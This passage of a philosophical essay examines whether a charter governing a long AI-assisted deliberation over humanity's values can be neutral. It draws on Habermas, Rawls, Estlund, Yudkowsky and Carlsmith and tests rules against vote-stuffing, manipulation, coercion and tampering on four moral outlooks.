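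Designers can't stay neutral by declining to choose. A self-driving car needs a setting for passengers who never pick one. Baum cites a study in which energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how the car was programmed, so any default favours either passengers in a hurry or the people who live with the pollution. Similarly, a charter that doesn't mention copying lets Vera and her 201 copies cast 202 votes.

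### Three places to look for a standard

Baum suggests three tests of whether an influence on the result is good or bad, without insisting that any of them is correct. The first is whether an existing collective process, such as an elected parliament, supports the influence. This test is easy to apply where democratic laws forbid murder or fraud, but it gives no answer in a dictatorship, where the laws didn't come from such a process. There is also no worldwide parliament to judge a worldwide deliberation.

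An existing electorate may also be unjust. In 1959, about two-thirds of the Swiss men who voted opposed letting women vote in national elections, and in 1971 about two-thirds supported it. By this test, the campaign for women's suffrage was a bad influence in 1959 and a good one in 1971.

The second test is whether an influence improves the choice of who counts, how the process measures their values or how it combines them. The suffrage campaign passed this test from the start if an electorate of both sexes is better than one of men only. Most people now agree that it is, but they rely on a view about equality that the test doesn't supply. The test also doesn't rule out killing opponents if only the living count.

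The third test is whether the influence is acceptable under a moral theory that doesn't depend on anyone's vote. Many such theories forbid murder, so this test fills the gaps in the other two. But someone must choose the theory, and theories that forbid murder still differ on digital minds, religious education and much else that the deliberation is supposed to settle.

Drafters could use all three tests, but they would need a rule for when the tests conflict, and choosing that rule would be another value judgement. Philosophers have proposed several ways to justify a standard without first choosing a moral theory.

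### What people accept by arguing

One proposal is to find the standard in the act of arguing. The legal philosopher Robert Alexy set out rules of discussion that Habermas adopted in the 1980s. Under these rules, anyone able to speak and act may take part, make or question any claim, and express their attitudes, wishes and needs. Nobody may use force to stop others from exercising these rights.

Habermas held that people who argue against such rules contradict themselves, because they rely on the rules when they argue. If Otto says he *convinced* Ines by drugging her, he is misusing the word. To convince someone is to give them reasons they are free to reject, so anyone who sincerely tries to convince others has already accepted that force doesn't count.

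This gives good support to a ban on threats during the debate and some support to a ban on trickery. But Otto can bribe and threaten people without claiming to convince anyone. Alexy later added that even a ruler who doesn't care about being right has a reason to act as if he did, because in the long run ruling by argument takes fewer resources than ruling by force alone. That may be true of human police forces, but machines that could enforce any order with few resources would remove that reason.

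Habermas cautioned that rules people can't avoid accepting within a discussion don't automatically govern what they do outside it. An employer can respect Ines's right to speak in a meeting and fire her the next day without contradicting anything he said in the meeting.

The argument also supports an equal voice, but not necessarily an equal vote. All of Vera's copies can speak and act, so Alexy's first rule allows them all to join the debate. It doesn't settle how many votes they should have, because an argument is no stronger when 202 people repeat it. Alexy's rules therefore allow, but don't require, a charter that lets copies speak but divides their vote.

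A religious traditionalist may reject the rules outright. A monk can give a visitor reasons for his vow of obedience without agreeing that everyone in his monastery may question everything. He has only agreed to answer the visitor's question, which is a much smaller commitment.

### Agreeing before anyone knows the result

Another approach is to have people agree on a method before they know what result it will give, as in Arbital's comparison with two physicists who disagree about an electron's mass. Arbital also argues that, before anyone has computed the results, Alice can give Carol, Dennis and Evelyn little reason why a machine should follow her extrapolated wishes instead of Bob's. They would agree only if they expected her wishes to be closer to theirs than Bob's were. If she can't show that, including everyone is the obvious compromise.

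The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks. An electron has the same mass whatever method physicists choose, and they can test the method on quantities they already know. There is no agreed set of correct values for testing an extrapolation. Yudkowsky himself thinks it unlikely that there is one grand moral theory for everyone to find, and expects people will have to settle much of the answer by making decisions.

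People can also guess the result in advance. Suppose a traditionalist values a future that upholds his faith at 10 and one that abandons it at 0. He could instead accept a fixed settlement now that protects his community, and he values that settlement at 6. He should prefer the extrapolation only if he thinks it has more than a 60% chance of upholding his faith.

Yudkowsky argues that people who want their morality alone to be law lose nothing by agreeing to the extrapolation, because it will discover that morality if its truth would be evident to anyone who listened with an open mind. This should satisfy someone who thinks honest inquiry leads to God. But many religions teach that pride or sin distorts human reasoning, and a believer in one of them might expect a mind that thinks faster to reach wrong conclusions sooner. Two equally devout people could put the chance that the extrapolation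 discovers their morality at 90% and 10%, so the method already favours one theology over the other.

Arbital also appeals to ordinary decency, asking how someone who controlled such a machine could be least overbearing. Giving everyone a volcano lair because the programmer likes volcano lairs would be inconsiderate to people who don't want one. Extrapolating only what the programmer's friends want would be unfair to everyone else. Granting people's stated wishes would let them harm themselves. Doing what everyone would want if they knew more seems the least objectionable option left.

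The appeal works on people who already think that a powerful person should avoid imposing on others, but they still disagree about what counts as imposing. A commenter on the Arbital page imagines becoming dictator of the world tomorrow. The dictator could be considerate by dividing all resources equally or by leaving everything as it was, but people could justifiably object to either.

### Different reasons for the same rule

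In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls gave up the search for a single justification for political rules. He described an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different moral views support the same rules, each for their own reasons, without having to settle which reason is right. A Christian may oppose threats against voters because each voter is made in God's image, and a utilitarian may oppose them because frightened people make poor decisions.

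Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce, which each side keeps only while it is too weak to win. In an overlapping consensus, people support the rules on moral grounds and would keep them even if they became stronger. This difference matters a lot in a long reflection because the balance of power may change many times.

But Rawls asked for agreement only among *reasonable* views. People who hold such views want fair terms of cooperation with others they regard as free and equal, and they accept that thoughtful people will keep disagreeing about religion and morality. Without this limit, a single fanatic could veto every rule. But the limit also means that the consensus depends partly on who is asked. Someone who thinks heretics are dangerous enemies would reject the charter, but his objection doesn't count under Rawls's definition.

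Rawls's kind of liberalism counts only the objections of people it considers reasonable. In a 1998 article, "The Insularity of the Reasonable", the philosopher David Estlund argued that a closed sect could likewise count only its own members' objections, and all its members would agree. Each group approves of its own rule about whose objections count, so approval can't show which rule is right. Estlund concluded that Rawls's kind of liberalism has to claim that its own rule is the true one.

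### When the process approves its own rules

A process that can rewrite its own rules may approve different rules depending on where it started. Yudkowsky suggests that the machine could compare the possible starting points and the procedures they lead to, and look for one that is clearly best. If one were clearly best by every standard people have proposed, the choice of starting point would hardly matter. Otherwise the machine would have to judge them by a standard inherited from its own starting point.

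Vera's case shows that a rule's winning a vote held under that same rule proves little. Suppose the members vote on whether to keep the roll closed to new minds, and each supports the rule that helps their side win. If the roll is closed during the vote, they vote 600 to 400 to keep it closed. If it is open, Vera's copies vote too, and the result is 601 to 600 to keep it open.

Rigging also makes a process more likely to approve its own rules. Suppose a fair process approves its rules 95% of the time and a rigged one 99% of the time, because whoever rigged it also controls the review. An observer who was 80% sure that a process was fair should drop to about 79% after learning that it approved its own rules.

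Disapproval is more useful than approval, because if people reject a rule even in a vote held under that rule, as with the 15 who turned against preaching because of a sermon, something is probably wrong with it. This kind of review can catch the drafters' honest mistakes but not a takeover.

### Fair procedures and right answers

Some drafters may want to defend the charter only as fair, without asking whether it leads to good results. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund objects that tossing a coin is fair too, since it gives every side the same chance. Most people wouldn't settle a serious public question that way, presumably because they think a vote after discussion is more likely to reach a good decision. They must then have some idea of a good decision that doesn't depend on the procedure.

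Estlund argues that this doesn't justify handing power to the wisest, because being right about something doesn't give a person authority over others, who may reasonably doubt that person's wisdom. He therefore wants a procedure that does better than chance on grounds acceptable to every qualified point of view. As common ground, he lists disasters that people holding any of these views would want to avoid: war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide.

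The list works well for judging governments, which regularly face such dangers and have a record of handling them. It is less useful for judging whether a deliberation could decide well whether to fill the galaxy with digital minds. A procedure might be excellent at preventing famines and no better than chance at answering that question. Estlund's approach also brings back the dispute over whose point of view is qualified.

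### Values inside "knowing more"

Value extrapolation appears to avoid some of this because it relies only on what people would want under better conditions. It is much less partisan than a list of approved conclusions, but it still requires choices about values.

In an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that pluralism, tolerance and inclusiveness towards other people's values are themselves among our values. Someone who extrapolates everybody's wishes because it seems fair is acting on these values, and a person who doesn't hold them lacks that reason for doing so.

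He has also examined the idea that people should value whatever an ideal version of them would value. A novel might contain no falsehoods or logical mistakes but still reliably turn its readers into egoists. If an altruist learns that it would do this to her too, she has to ask whether her ideal self has read it. If that self has read everything, it is an egoist and glad to be one; otherwise, whoever defined that self excluded the novel because of the values it produces.

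A designer could define the ideal conditions without consulting the altruist, perhaps as having all the relevant information. But a mind that could hold so much information might be so unlike hers that she would have no reason to trust its verdict. Defining the conditions by her present opinions would keep the result recognisably hers, but it would also preserve any prejudices she has about books. Asking her ideal self to define them would be circular, because her ideal self is whoever she would be under those conditions.

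Extrapolation still has some use despite these problems. If Fred wants the diamond and doesn't know which box it is in, nearly any definition of "knowing more" gives the same answer. But the definitions give different answers to the questions people most want help with, such as whether to give up a faith or whether pleasure is all that matters.

### Testing the protections on four outlooks

None of these arguments shows that a charter can be neutral, but some of its rules may still be acceptable to people with very different values. The test here uses simplified versions of four outlooks:

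- The **total utilitarian** judges the future by the sum of everyone's well-being, and wants new minds to count as much as existing ones.
- The **contractualist**, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, wants rules that nobody could reasonably reject.
- The **religious traditionalist** thinks that hearing some arguments corrupts people.
- The **competitor** wants values to win by attracting and producing supporters, and trusts rivalry more than any charter.

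| Protection against | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Traditionalist | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote-stuffing | Accepts it if voters consider new minds' welfare | Accepts it if new minds get some say | Accepts it for machines but not for children | Accepts it for invented people only |
| Manipulation | Accepts it if it improves the result | Accepts it | Wants to keep some arguments out | Accepts a ban on fraud |
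| Coercion | Accepts it | Accepts it and wants guaranteed subsistence | Accepts it but wants to keep shunning | Accepts it for violence but not for economic pressure |
| Tampering | Accepts it | Accepts it | Accepts it for ballots but may refuse a brain scan | Accepts it |

Tampering causes the least disagreement. All four want officials to count each ballot as it was cast, and even a dishonest faction may want this if it thinks its rivals have better hackers. Value extrapolation causes more disagreement because, even with an accurate record of people's beliefs, programmers must decide whether the machine should treat belief in God as a value to respect or as a factual claim to check.

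People with different values disagree much more about rules against vote-stuffing. They can all agree to remove nonexistent people from the roll, but closing the roll also excludes new minds that do exist. The utilitarian has a reason to support a closed roll, because she cares more about new minds' welfare than about their votes, and Vera could design voters who wanted everyone to be miserable. But her support depends on what the voters on the roll would do with their power. Suppose 10 billion people are on the roll and a trillion minds come later. The voters may unanimously pass a policy that gives each of them 1 unit of well-being and takes 0.1 from each later mind, even though they would gain 10 billion units in total and the later minds would lose 100 billion.

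The contractualist thinks a mind created the day after the roll closes can reasonably object to being shut out for life, and existing members can reasonably object to losing every vote to whoever owns the most computers. He would probably accept a reserved share of the votes or independent trustees.

The traditionalist may object most to a rule that makes families divide a fixed number of votes. North America's Amish number about 400,000 and have doubled roughly every 20 years. If that continued for a century, about 12.8 million Amish would share the votes of today's 400,000. They have large families because of how they think people should live, not to win votes, but the rule would treat them as if they were stuffing the roll. The competitor would also object, but because he thinks that raising more children in a way of life is a legitimate way for it to prevail.

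The rule against manipulation causes the deepest conflict between values. In 1987, a federal appeals court ruled against Christian parents in Tennessee who objected to their children's school reading books. It reasoned that reading about an idea doesn't require anyone to accept it. In 2025, the US Supreme Court sided with religious parents in Maryland who wanted to withdraw their children from lessons using storybooks with gay and transgender characters. A charter that requires every adviser to present all sides follows the 1987 court's reasoning, so a traditionalist who thinks exposure to some ideas is itself harmful will see the rule as requiring that harm.

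He would also do badly on some tests of manipulation. One such test treats a technique as suspect if it could have led people to any conclusion. A religious upbringing fails that test, since the same child raised by another family would probably have a different faith. Love for one's family or home town fails too, since most people would have loved a different one just as much. Drafters could exempt these attachments, but then they would be deciding which unreasoned influences to respect.

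A limited rule might let any adult decline to hear an argument, but not stop other adults from hearing it. The traditionalist would lose some control over his community, but he wouldn't be forced to listen to anything. The rule doesn't settle who decides what children hear. Some children will never hear the case for leaving if their parents decide, but if officials decide, some communities may not survive the reflection.

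Rules against **coercion** become controversial once someone lists the penalties they cover. All four oppose violence, but the Amish shun baptised members who break with the church. A woman who expects to lose her friends and family if she speaks out isn't entirely free to speak, yet her community can reply that nobody should have to keep company with her. The competitor could say much the same about boycotts and dismissals. Guaranteed subsistence protects her from poverty but not from loneliness, and the competitor may resent paying for it. A secret ballot is easier for everyone to accept because it protects her vote without restricting how her neighbours treat her.

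Under such rules, the contractualist gets most of what he wants, while the traditionalist and the competitor have to give up the most. Rawls accepted that a constitution can't be neutral in its effects, because any set of institutions makes some ways of life easier to pass on than others. But he thought a constitution could still be neutral in its aims, meaning that it isn't designed to favour one way of life. This distinction between effects and aims is a fair defence of a secret ballot. It is a weaker defence of a closed roll, because the drafters know in advance that closing the roll reduces the influence of fast-growing groups.

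### A few stated commitments or a floor under the outcome

Drafters could respond by keeping only the rules that are acceptable under all four outlooks: an honest count, no invented participants and no violence. Vera's copies are real and non-violent, and each would cast an honest ballot, so she would still win by 601 to 600 under this charter. Keeping only these rules would therefore remove the process's main protection against manufactured minds.

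It seems better to add a few commitments beyond the common ground and state them openly. A charter could say that nobody should gain power over others by creating voters, that minds should change by methods people would accept in advance, and that mistakes should stay correctable. Vera could then argue against those principles directly instead of having to infer them from rules presented as neutral. Some people may stay out because of the stated commitments, but they would probably have discovered them anyway when officials first ruled against them.

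The closed roll is among the most disputed rules and among those that most need entrenchment, because once Vera's copies have votes, they can vote to keep them. A compromise that made agreed rules hard to amend and disputed ones easy would therefore leave the roll too easy to change. Drafters can ease this problem by giving new minds protection and a limited share of influence, but pretending that the roll is an agreed rule would not help.

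Another option is to restrict the outcome, so that less depends on whether the procedure is fair. Baum thinks a carefully designed mixture of fixed ethics and society's values may be best, though he sees a case for either alone.

His own hybrid lets an AI system follow society's values only where this doesn't significantly reduce total well-being, so much depends on what counts as significant. If the best available future scores 100 and people prefer one that scores 95, they can have it under a tolerance of 10% but not 1%. Advanced technology could make the gap far larger. If a galaxy full of blissful digital minds would score 1,000 times as much as anything people would choose for themselves, the system would hardly ever follow their wishes. The utilitarian would welcome that result, but the other three would not.

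People could still rig the hybrid. Baum points out that they might manipulate a system designed to promote good experiences by altering sentient beings' capacity to have them. Vera could design minds that felt pleasure a million times more intensely than humans when their side got its way. She would need no votes, because the system would count their pleasure directly.

A thinner floor, such as a ban on torture and extermination, favours fewer theories and leaves people more to decide. A utilitarian might object when torturing one person would greatly benefit many others, but she too has reason to fear what a rigged process could do. Such a floor is easier to defend than the hybrid because it sets a minimum without specifying what the system should maximise.

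Floors can also make people more willing to take part. The traditionalist who valued a future without his faith at 0 needed more than a 60% chance of success to give up a settlement worth 6. If the charter guaranteed that his community could survive whatever the deliberation concluded, and he valued that at 5, a chance of just over 20% would be enough. But other communities would ask for similar guarantees, and some of these would conflict, such as a parent's right to raise a child in the faith and the child's right to leave. If the drafters granted a thousand such requests, they would have written much of the list of values that the deliberation was supposed to replace.
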